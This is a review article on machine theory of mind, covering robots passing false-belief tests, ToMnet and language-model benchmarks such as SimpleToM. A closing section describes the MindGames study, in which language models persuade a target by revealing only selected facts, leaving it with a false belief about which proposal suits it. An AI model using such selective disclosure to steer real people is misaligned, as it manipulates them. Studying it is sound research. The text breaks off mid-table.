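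Sally believes φ in world *w* if φ is true in every world that her arrows lead to from *w*.

Such a model represents ignorance and false belief differently. Suppose the cube is in box 2. If Sally has arrows from the actual world to one world with the cube in box 1 and another with it in box 2, she doesn't know where it is. If her only arrow from the actual world leads to the world with the cube in box 1, she falsely believes it is there.

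Some of the facts in a world are about who can see whom. "Sally sees Anne" means that Sally is watching Anne and will notice whatever Anne does. Every agent always sees herself. When something happens, the robot uses these facts to update its model:

- It makes two copies of all the worlds. The old copy keeps its facts and arrows.
- In the new copy, it changes the facts that the event has changed. The actual world is now in this copy.
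- Agents who noticed the event keep their arrows within the new copy.
- For agents who did not notice, the arrows from the new copy lead into the old one, where the event never happened.

An agent notices an event if she sees the person who caused it, or if the event changes who she can see or who can see her. Sally and Anne therefore both notice when Sally leaves the room. Finally, the robot discards any world that can't be reached by following arrows from the actual world, since those worlds don't affect what anyone believes.

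Pepper's version of the Sally-Anne test uses coloured cubes instead of a marble, and numbered boxes instead of a basket and a box.

| Event | Cube in the actual world | Where Sally's arrow leads | Where Anne's arrow leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are in the room | In no box | The actual world | The actual world |
| Sally puts the cube in box 1 | Box 1 | The actual world | The actual world |
| Sally leaves | Box 1 | The actual world | The actual world |
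| Anne takes the cube out of box 1 | In no box | A world with the cube in box 1 | The actual world |
| Anne puts the cube in box 2 | Box 2 | A world with the cube in box 1 | The actual world |

For the first three rows one world is enough, because both agents notice everything and the old copy drops out each time. The model splits when Anne takes the cube out. Sally doesn't see this, so her arrow leads into the old copy, where the cube is still in box 1. Anne's next move doubles the two worlds to four, but only two of them can be reached from the actual world. (One of the two that the robot discards has the cube in both boxes at once.)

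To answer "Where does Sally believe the red cube is?", Pepper follows Sally's arrow from the actual world and answers box 1. If someone asks where the cube really is, Pepper checks the actual world and answers box 2.

The robot can answer second-order questions using the same two worlds. To find where Anne thinks Sally believes the cube is, it follows Anne's arrow, which stays in the actual world, and then Sally's, which leads to the world where the cube is in box 1. So Anne knows that Sally is mistaken. To find where Sally thinks Anne believes the cube is, the robot follows the arrows in the opposite order. Sally's arrow leads to the other world and Anne's stays there, so Sally thinks that Anne also believes the cube is in box 1. A question with ten layers would need ten steps, but no additional worlds.

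### A mistake about a belief

Dissing and Bolander designed a second-order task on paper, and then acted it out in front of the robot without programming anything specially for it. Three people, A, B and C, start in the room with the red cube in box 1:

1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves the cube back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

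Now A and B both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, though B is right only by luck, because the cube has moved twice since B last saw it. Each is wrong about what the other believes. A doesn't know that B ever touched the cube, so A thinks B still believes it is in box 1. B missed A's return, so B thinks A still believes it is in box 1.

A robot that recorded only where each person last saw the cube (or "registered" it, in Butterfill and Apperly's sense) would record box 2 for both people and detect no false belief. Pepper's model ended up with four worlds, and Pepper answered that A believes the cube is in box 2 and that A believes B believes it is in box 1. As far as Dissing and Bolander know, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before.

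### Fifty people, and many repeated moves

Two cameras on tripods filmed the scene. Software detected people's faces and body positions, and printed markers identified the cubes and boxes. If a hand entered a small sphere around a cube, the robot recorded that the person had picked it up. If the cube then disappeared near the opening of a box, the robot recorded that the person had put it inside. For simplicity, the robot assumed that everyone in the room could see everyone else.

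Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 runs, in different places and lighting. When Pepper missed an action, the experimenters asked the person to repeat it. The robot correctly identified the participants' false beliefs in all 25 runs, but in most runs someone had to repeat at least one action, usually because they had moved a cube too quickly, which blurred the marker.

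These trials tested the robot's cameras more than its reasoning. If the robot registers every event correctly, the logic guarantees the right answer for any task made up of the kinds of action it supports, so 25 correct answers were to be expected. The robot might still have failed to register an event, and in most runs it needed help to register them all, such as someone moving a cup again more slowly. People in an office would not know to do this.

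### When Pepper speaks

A robot that knows what people believe can tell them what they need to hear and otherwise keep quiet. Dissing and Bolander programmed two situations in which Pepper decides whether to speak. In the first, a person *i* says that she has come to pick up an object *c*. The robot then looks for any box *x* that satisfies

In(c, x) ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub> In(c, x)

This means the object is in box *x* and the person does not believe it is there. If there is such a box, Pepper tells her where the object is. Otherwise, she already knows, and Pepper says nothing.

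In the second situation, nobody says anything. When the person reaches for a box *b*, Pepper assumes that she wants something she believes is in it, and looks for any object *x* that satisfies

¬In(x, b) ∧ B<sub>i</sub> In(x, b)

This picks out the things she wrongly believes are in the box. For each one, Pepper tells her which box it is in now, in case she is looking for it.

The second query tests for a false belief. The first is broader because it checks only that the person doesn't believe the object is in box *x*, which is also true of someone who has no idea where it is. This does no harm, since she would want to be told too. But both rules are narrow, because Pepper doesn't consider whether she wants something else in the box or is only moving the box out of the way. Dissing and Bolander suggest that a more general robot would use epistemic planning, which searches for actions that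 bring about desired facts and beliefs.

### What the model leaves out

The model cannot represent the robot itself as mistaken. It treats whatever Pepper has recorded as the actual world, so if Pepper misses a move, the robot will take its own error as the truth and a person's correct belief as false. It might then "correct" someone who was right.

It also can't represent how people recover from false beliefs. Suppose Sally comes back and takes the cube out of box 2 herself. The update removes the fact that the cube is in box 2 from every world in the new copy. But in the world that Sally's arrow leads to, the cube is in box 1, so the update leaves it there. By this rule, Sally still believes that the cube is in box 1 while she is holding it.

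Deleting the worlds that conflict with what she has just found out would not fix this, because her only arrow leads to such a world. Without it she would have no arrows, and by the definition of belief she would then believe everything, including contradictions. Dissing and Bolander instead propose plausibility models, which rank worlds by how likely an agent thinks they are. If the world she thought most likely turns out to be wrong, she can switch to another. The same change would let the robot recover from its own mistakes.

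Another limit is that every agent in Pepper's model is always certain, although the logic can represent ignorance. This is because Pepper begins with a single world, and each update gives every agent exactly one arrow from each world. If someone is out of the room when the cube goes into box 1, in the model she believes that the cube is in no box, when she may have no idea where it is.

A probabilistic model can avoid this. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) gave another Pepper a model that assigns probabilities both to where a person thinks a toy is and to whether he wants it. The scene was based on a helping task that Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello had used with infants. The robot starts by giving every possibility the same probability. If the person doesn't see the toy being moved and goes to the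 empty box, the robot concludes that he wants the toy and points to where it really is. If he saw the toy being moved and still goes to the empty box, the robot concludes that he isn't interested in the toy and says so.

In simulations, the model tracked beliefs well, but it was worse at inferring what the person wanted when he wasn't near either box. He wanted the toy half of the time, but the model inferred this less than 40% of the time. The demonstration with the real robot used actors, so it shows that the system can run on a robot but not how well it would work with people who haven't rehearsed.

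### From markers to ordinary video

Leonardo relied on markers, as did Dissing and Bolander's Pepper. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that works from ordinary video, without markers on people or objects. The system detects people and objects in each camera's picture, then searches for the account of the scene that best fits all the pictures. It penalises accounts in which an object changes colour, jumps too far between frames or appears in different places to different cameras. It also keeps track of who is holding what, so that it can follow a cup hidden in someone's hand. It assumes that each person remembers the objects in an area as they were when she last saw them.

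In one set of recordings, four cameras film three people moving 12 to 16 cups, many of which look alike. The researchers asked the system 200 questions about where a person thought a cup was. It answered 81% correctly, compared with 39% for a program that picked at random among objects that looked like the right one. On 100 questions about simpler scenes filmed with a single camera, it scored 94%, compared with 46% for random guessing. It did about equally well whether the person's belief was true (94%) or false (93%), so it wasn't just reporting where things really were.

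Some of these scenes involve mistakes about identity. For example, a man puts a cup of noodles in a microwave and leaves, and someone else replaces it with their own. If the cups look the same, the man will think the one in the microwave is his. The system predicts this by looking for a matching object near where he left his cup. If the cups are different colours, it predicts that he won't be fooled. Comparing appearances avoids part of the problem with a robot that gives each object a single identifying number, but it works only when the mistake comes from how things look.

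In another scene, someone empties a milk box while a second person is away. The second person returns and reaches for the empty box. The system infers that he wants milk and selects the full box for him. If he had watched the first person empty the box, the system would infer that he wants to throw it away, and would select the empty one.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, but no other program for the task was publicly available. An error rate of 19% would be a nuisance in a robot that interrupted people to correct them. The system also answers only questions about recordings, whereas Pepper has to decide in time whether to speak, and Leonardo has to decide what to open.

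### What people conclude from a pass

People who see a robot pass or fail a false-belief test usually know nothing about its stores or possible worlds. *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, by Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues (2019), examined how such people judge the robot. Sixty adults watched an online video of NAO, a small humanoid robot, taking a Sally-Anne test in which someone moved a ball from under a cup to under a bag. NAO answered the two control questions correctly. The video then stopped, and the viewers predicted how NAO would answer the belief question. About three quarters expected it to pass. Some viewers then saw it answer "under the cup", and the others saw it answer "under the bag".

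Viewers rated the robot as more intelligent if they saw it pass than if they saw it fail. Compared with the same viewers' earlier ratings, these ratings rose after a pass and fell after a failure. Seeing the robot pass also made people think it was better at working out what others think, predicting what they will believe or do, and adapting to what they know, but did not make it seem more alive.

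One of the clearest differences was in whether viewers thought the robot could tell people apart and remember who they were. The answer about the ball is hardly evidence of either ability, so viewers seem to have drawn general conclusions about the robot's social abilities from one sentence. The researchers had scripted both answers, and NAO had no model of anybody's beliefs in either video.

The effect may not carry over to working with a robot. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 98 people worked face to face with a Pepper robot. Each participant saw three coloured balls go into three boxes, then left to fill in a questionnaire while an experimenter secretly swapped two of the balls. When they returned, participants asked for the balls in a certain order and Pepper pointed to boxes. The robot tracked the false beliefs of 50 participants and tried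 to correct them when they mattered, but went along with whatever the other 48 said.

The two groups did not differ in how much they trusted the robot, how warm or competent they found it, or how much of a mind they thought it had. Only 8 of the 50 accepted the correction. The other 42 had watched the balls go into the boxes and trusted their memory over what the robot told them.

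## Can a network learn about false beliefs by watching other agents?

Leonardo and Pepper passed their tests because engineers had programmed in how seeing leads to believing. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) wanted a machine to learn this for itself. Their network, ToMnet, watches agents move around a maze and learns to predict what they will do next. Nobody tells it what the agents want or how far they can see.

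### Three networks and a maze

Each maze is an 11-by-11 grid with some walls, four coloured objects and a star. An agent earns one point for reaching the star and another for reaching the object of its favourite colour. The episode ends when it reaches any of the four objects, so it should go to the star first. The agents are neural networks with memory that learned the task by trial and error. They see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around them. ToMnet sees the whole maze and every move, but is not given the agent's reward function, policy or field of view.

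ToMnet has three parts:

- The character network reads four past episodes of an agent and condenses them into a short list of numbers, which can capture such things as its favourite colour.
- The mental-state network reads that list and the agent's moves so far in the current episode, and produces a description of the agent's present state of mind.
- The prediction network combines both outputs with the current maze. It gives a probability for each possible next move, the chance that the agent will reach each object, and the squares where it is likely to spend its time.

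During training, a program compares these predictions with what the agent did and adjusts all three parts together. No part of the design is reserved for beliefs. If ToMnet learns to distinguish what an agent has seen from what is really there, it does so because the distinction improves its predictions.

### The Sally-Anne test in a maze

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the four objects trade places at random, with a probability of 0.1, when an agent reached the star. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next move was the same as if nothing had changed. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones. Each set came from only ten networks, which they copied with the colours relabelled so that the copies had different favourites. The test agents were therefore new, but had learned the same task in the same way as the training agents.

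In a hand-made version of the test, an agent saw its favourite object and went to the star, after which the object was either swapped or left in place. The swap made the agent much less likely to turn back towards the object's old place when that place was within two squares, where the agent could see it, and had no effect when it was further away. ToMnet predicted this pattern.

The researchers then checked ordinary mazes. For each one they compared the agent's next move with and without a swap, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If *P* and *Q* are the agent's probabilities for each move *a* in the two cases, and *M* is their average, the divergence is

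D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a) / M(a)]

The score is 0 if the swap makes no difference and 1 if the agent's possible moves are completely different afterwards. If an agent would have gone left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the swap reverses those percentages, the score is 0.53.

ToMnet correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect an agent's next move less than nearby ones. But the agents did not react to swaps outside their view, while the effect ToMnet predicted shrank gradually with distance and did not disappear for swaps the agents could not see. ToMnet also predicted that an agent that missed a swap would correct its course later. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it inferred from past episodes how far each one could see and adjusted its predictions.

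The researchers were most surprised that the training data didn't need to include swaps. A ToMnet that had never seen a swap produced curves of the same shape, so it can't simply have memorised how agents behave after missing one.

### Predicting what an agent would report

This version of ToMnet could only predict behaviour. For a later version, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, by giving a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the object being absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from an agent's behaviour, and it predicted that agents with narrow views would report false beliefs more often.

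The agents supplied the labels for this training by reporting their own beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this method won't scale to the real world in its current form, since people rarely announce what they believe and no observer could predict their beliefs about everything. Even in the maze, the method has a further problem, because the agents' reports were a separate output from the same memory and had no influence on their moves. ToMnet therefore learned to predict what an agent would report, which might differ from whatever guided its behaviour.

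### A theory of mind, or a rule about distance?

Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a "representational" theory of mind, which treats agents as acting on their own picture of the world, just by watching competent agents, but their results also fit a simpler explanation.

An agent in these mazes sees whatever lies within a fixed window around it, so the objects it can't see are the distant ones. ToMnet could have learned that distant objects have little influence on an agent's next move, without tracking what the agent had seen. Such a rule would explain the gradual fading of its predictions. It would also explain why ToMnet succeeds without swaps in training, because agents ignore distant objects they haven't discovered even in a maze where nothing moves.

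Both tests also measure only how much a swap changes a prediction. A network that ignored everything more than two squares from the agent would get a perfect score for next moves, even if it had not learned that the agent was heading for the place where it last saw its favourite object and could not distinguish an agent with a false belief from one with no belief.

ToMnet does more than ignore distant objects, since it predicts that a distant swap will eventually change where the agent goes. But it could get this right by learning that agents tend to end up at their favourite colour, wherever it is. ToMnet also adjusts to agents' different fields of view, which takes more than one fixed distance, though a separate distance for each agent would be enough.

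This is the familiar objection that a network could predict actions from a rule about behaviour without representing beliefs, but it is easier to test here because the experimenter controls the network's training data. One could add walls that block the agents' view and train ToMnet on episodes without swaps. In the first test, two objects would trade places close to the agent but hidden behind a wall. A rule about distance predicts that the agent will react, whereas a network that tracks what agents see should predict that it will carry on as before. In the second test, the agent would watch a swap and then walk far away. Because the agent saw the change, ToMnet should predict that it will head for the new location, even though the objects are now distant. In both tests, the experimenter should score where ToMnet predicts the agent will go, as well as whether its prediction changes.

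Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) considered the original swap test too simple, so in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* they built a series of rooms in which the light goes out when the agent leaves. The observer sees only the lit room, so to recognise a false belief it has to remember what each room contained on the agent's last visit. Their network stores past events separately and looks up the relevant ones, while ToMnet compresses an agent's whole history into one list of numbers. After training on three rooms, their network predicted an agent's preferences in five rooms better than ToMnet did. They also report that memory helped especially with the demanding false-belief tasks. Better memory doesn't rule out shortcuts, but the five-room test does take the network beyond the conditions it trained on.

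### What the critics say

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts can explain many of the findings on theory of mind in deep learning, because the tasks have been too narrow. They want researchers to use complex, open-ended environments instead. The same problem has since appeared in training data for language models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that models can reach 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks by exploiting accidental patterns. Questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable to shortcuts when a model can answer them just by tracking where things are.

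Another criticism, made in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that ToMnet sees the entire maze and only ever answers one type of question, about what an agent will do. Its training in effect determines what it pays attention to, whereas a person who sees Anne move the marble has to realise, without being asked, that Sally's belief now matters.

ToMnet also needed a great deal of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet took 32 million examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled examples a day. The total matches the published training details, which give two million batches of 16. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since an infant may not start from scratch as ToMnet does. Still,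 needing this much data is a real obstacle for a robot that has to learn from people, because nobody can film everyday human behaviour millions of times, the way a computer can generate maze episodes.

Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, compared the learning signals of brains and machines. They concluded that scaling up the algorithms of the time with more data and larger networks would probably not produce human-level theory of mind. ToMnet's results in small mazes can't confirm or refute that forecast.

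### Learning from oneself

An agent can get around the shortage of labels by using its own beliefs as labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues had mentioned this possibility but warned that such data might be biased and noisy. Bianco and Ognibene (2022) tried it in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*. Their agent searches a maze for a target while keeping a probability for each place the target might be. It records its own moves, goals and beliefs, and a network learns from these records to predict the goals and beliefs of others. Leonardo reran its own programs each time it interpreted a person, whereas this agent's experience is used only to train the network.

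The mazes again had 11 by 11 squares, and the agent could see the target only within a 5-by-5 window. Three other objects served as distractors. Bianco and Ognibene compared a network that learned to predict beliefs, goals and actions with one that learned to predict only goals and actions. They trained each version from 18 random starting points and measured how often it identified the target.

| Situation | Training mazes | Correct with belief training | Correct without it |
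|---|---|---|---|
| All test cases | 5 | 59.26% | 61.51% |
| All test cases | 25 | 69.45% | 67.57% |
| Target hidden from the searcher | 15 | 58.17% | 51.11% |
| Target hidden from the searcher | 300 | 61.61% | 63.11% |

Training the network to predict beliefs as well as goals helped most when it had a moderate amount of data and the target was hidden. Bianco and Ognibene think the extra task kept the network from memorising its examples, which would explain why the benefit shrank when examples were plentiful. The two kinds of prediction shared only the network's early layers, and the network did not use its belief predictions to predict goals, so a better score doesn't show that it inferred goals from beliefs.

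The agent also has to assume that others resemble it. To test this, the researchers made the observed searchers plan less carefully, so that some took up to four times as long to find the target. For the weakest planners, the advantage of belief training fell from 1.87 percentage points to 0.83 with 25 training mazes, and from one point to zero with 120.

*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) compares the hidden-target case to a false-belief test. That case involves ignorance rather than a false belief, because the searcher doesn't know where the target is and nobody has moved it. The experiment shows that an agent can use its own beliefs as labels, but not that it would learn to predict Sally's mistake.

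### From watching to taking part

ToMnet only watched other agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to put it inside an agent that has to deal with others. Several groups have since done something similar in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to deliver soups.

In *ToMCAT*, Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025) gave a cook a modified ToMnet that works from the cook's own partial view of the kitchen. The network predicts a teammate's next action and preferences, and a planner uses the network's internal description of the teammate to generate plans for both cooks. Each soup earned 20 points. With recordings of four earlier games with the same kind of teammate, the cook averaged 23.52 points, compared with 14.24 for a planner that knew only its own role. The advantage disappeared without the recordings, when the cook with the ToMnet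 scored 12.52. Pairs of agents that had trained together averaged 41.96.

These predictions are about what a teammate wants and does, and they can help a cook even if its teammate is never mistaken. The same is true in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), where a network learns to recognise intentions, such as picking up an onion, from labels supplied by the game.

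*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to connecting false beliefs to action. Two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, play together. One writes out its reasoning while a program takes ten samples of its internal activity. The other learns to produce ten lists of numbers that match those samples, using only what it can see itself. In later games it no longer has access to its partner's reasoning, so it generates its own ten lists and takes them into account when deciding what to do.

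The method raised the average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent given its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the method achieved about half of the possible gain. It also added 17.3 points on average with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that was not used in the training.

For a false-belief test, Sivakumaran and colleagues added cupboards that hide their contents. One player puts three ingredients away and leaves, and a second player moves them. The model watches as a bystander and predicts where the first player will look. Over 50 runs, it answered 88% correctly after training, compared with 74% before. Training didn't improve its ability to identify where the ingredients really were, so the gain wasn't due to better tracking of objects. But the untrained model also reached 88% by taking the majority of three answers.

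The trained model uses its predictions to act in Overcooked, but both cooks receive a map of the whole kitchen at every turn, so they can rarely be wrong about where things are. In the cupboard test, a player does have a false belief, but the model only has to answer a question. To test whether the model can act on a partner's false belief, researchers could put the cupboards into a real game and measure whether the model brings its partner the onion before the partner opens an empty cupboard.

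## Do language models act on the false beliefs they recognise?

Large language models learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text, including many retellings of the Sally-Anne test. When these models began to answer false-belief questions correctly, researchers disagreed about whether they were reasoning about beliefs or recognising familiar stories. Researchers later studied whether a model that can state a person's false belief also uses it to predict what that person will do, to judge them fairly, or to choose its own actions.

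### Forty new stories and a transparent bag

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. For the 2024 version of his study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. Each task combined stories about a mistaken character with closely matched stories in which the character was right, and a model had to answer all of them correctly to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

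Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount in *Understanding Large Language Models* that Tomer Ullman had replied to the first version within weeks. In one of the usual stories, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and thinks it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and made similar small changes to other stories. GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, passed the original stories but often still attributed a false belief to the character in the altered ones.

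Kosinski's result shows that models could succeed on stories they had never read. Ullman's shows that a correct answer about a mistaken character is weak evidence of false-belief reasoning unless the model also answers correctly when the character isn't mistaken, because a model that has learned to name whatever is on the label will pass every ordinary version of the popcorn story.

In 2025, Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors to a poor grasp of the physical world. When they spelled out what a transparent bag allows a person to see, many of the errors disappeared. This suggests that the models could represent the character's belief once they were told what she had seen. But working out what someone can see is part of reasoning about her beliefs, and Pi and colleagues had done that part for the models.

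### What the statistics of language can explain

A model trained only on text might pick up enough from the way people write about beliefs to pass these tests. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, examined how far this goes with 41 models that anyone can download and inspect. In their 192 short passages, one character moves another's book, say from a box to a basket, either in front of the owner or while he is away. Each passage stops just before its last word ("John thinks the book is in the ..."), and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two possible endings:

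log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

A positive number means the model favours the original place, which is right if John missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds changed reliably with what John had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4% (guessing would give 50%). In an earlier study, 613 people each completed one of the passages, and they were right 82.7% of the time. Larger models did better, but what John had seen affected people's answers more than any model's. Text alone can therefore teach a model something about who knows what, though these models were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime and still did worse than people. The study didn't test the leading commercial models.

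The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Both people and models favoured the original place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John was mistaken. The size of the effect in people was close to the middle of the range for models. Writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, so a model can learn this association from text and could then get some false-belief stories right because of that one word.

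### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, kept words like "thinks", "sees" and "notices" out of their stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf to the cashier. Nothing in the story mentions what she knows, so the reader has to realise that nobody can see into a closed can. Each model then answers three questions, without being shown its earlier answers:

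- Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay for them.)
- Mary pays for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The question about what Mary knows tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to state what is in someone's mind. The questions about what she will do and whether it was reasonable test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that information for something else. Judging whether her action was reasonable takes the most steps, because a model has to work out what she knows, what a person who knew only that would do, and whether her action matches.

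The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws, locked phones and misconduct that nobody witnessed. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. They then tested 21 models on them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on every question.

| Model | What does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
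|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The lowest scores are the most informative. A model that guessed whether Mary acted reasonably would be right half the time, so GPT-4o's 15.3% means it consistently blamed people for ignoring things they couldn't have known. It made the same mistake as the onlooker who thinks Sally wanted to open an empty basket.

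Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always prevent this. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her walking past. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step, it described the danger and gave the same answer, because its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake. Across all the stories, this instruction raised GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour from 49.5% to only 62.8%.

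Reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knows worked much better. With the reminder, GPT-4o predicted behaviour correctly 82.8% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.9%. Claude's score for judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%.

The design may exaggerate the gap. In every story the character is unaware and her action is reasonable, so the right answer about her knowledge is always "no". A model that tends to answer "no" and to disapprove of risky behaviour would do well on questions about what Mary knows and badly on questions about whether she was reasonable, without reasoning about her. Stories in which Mary has seen the mould would help rule this out, as the transparent bag did for the older tests. But this tendency can't fully explain the gap, because models also do poorly on the question about what Mary will do, which has no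 "yes" or "no" answer.

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in the table. It did worse than o1-preview, which is about a year older, on both predicting and judging behaviour, so the gap did not simply close as models improved. These scores can't show whether the gap persists in the leading models of late 2026.

### Does a reminder reveal an ability or supply one?

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) investigated the reason for the gap. In its tests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4% of the time about what the characters in the SimpleToM stories knew, but only 28.9% of the time about what they would do. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model without a reminder, so the size of the gap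 depends on how researchers run the test, but it was large both times.

Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The model may lack some of the reasoning ability it needs to get from a belief to a behaviour (a capacity limitation), or it may have the relevant knowledge but not use it reliably (latent competence). If the ability is missing, developers have to train it, but if the model already has it, a better prompt might be enough.

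The effect of the reminder seems to favour latent competence, because the version Gu and colleagues used contained only the model's own earlier answer and so added no new fact about Mary. But it also pointed the model to the fact that mattered. A model that can't work this out for itself lacks an important part of applied theory of mind, because in a real situation nobody will remind it to consider what Mary knows.

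The effects of other kinds of help are even harder to interpret. Saxena and colleagues either put a solved example from the same kind of situation in the prompt or briefly trained the model on one and then undid the training. With the example in the prompt, Llama's score for predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had brought out a general ability to reason from beliefs, both scores should have risen. Llama may instead have learned something specific from the example, such as which type of answer tends to be right. Adding brief training to the reminder raised the overall scores of the three models they tested by between 1.3 and 5.5 points.

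Failing even with help doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either, since different help might have worked. On a harder test about beliefs and feelings that change over several scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave three models a table of every character's mental states. The best model still got only 42.2% right, with seven or eight answers to choose from. This suggests the models have trouble reasoning about mental states as well as noticing them, but they might have done better with a clearer table or different instructions.

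All three models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The reminder's large effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, suggests that the pattern is not limited to small models, but it doesn't show that the two hypotheses have the same merit for every model.

### Predicting what someone will do, and responding to it

A model that predicts Mary's behaviour uses information about her, but it still only answers a question. In 2025, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a model with literal theory of mind predicts "rock", and one with functional theory of mind also starts playing paper. We would expect a person who can predict the opponent's moves to adapt to them,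 but Riemer and colleagues found that language models often predicted a simple partner well and still responded badly. On their definition, the question of whether Mary will pay for the chips tests only literal theory of mind, although Gu and colleagues count it as applied theory of mind.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found a similar weakness in a game between an employee and an employer. In each of 150 rounds, the employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The model played the employee, and the employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, well below the human players. When the researchers made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it averaged 27.8, about as much as people did. Without this added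 step, GPT-5 did about as well as people.

The models earned more when they had to predict the employer's moves, even if their predictions were poor. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, and both still earned much more. The prompt may have helped partly by making the models change their own moves more often, since the groups that switched more tended to earn more. A good score in a game therefore doesn't show that a player has an accurate model of its opponent.

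### A game of persuasion

Persuasion seems to require a model of the other person's beliefs, because the persuader has to know what those beliefs are in order to change them. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues introduced a game, MindGames, to test this, and people did much better than OpenAI's o1-preview at its harder version. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a follow-up by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), tested o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers.

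The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. At the start, the target prefers C. If it knew everything, it would prefer B. It will choose A only if the persuader reveals two particular facts, for instance that A speeds up development, which the target wants, and that C reduces safety, which it also cares about. The persuader therefore wins by leaving the target with a false belief about which proposal suits it best.

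Revealing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both necessary ones. The result is highest for six facts, at 7.5%.

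In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to find out by asking. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored any argument that didn't reveal a fact about the proposals. Moore and colleagues then replaced it with people who had to act on assigned values, and finally with people who acted on their own.

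| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
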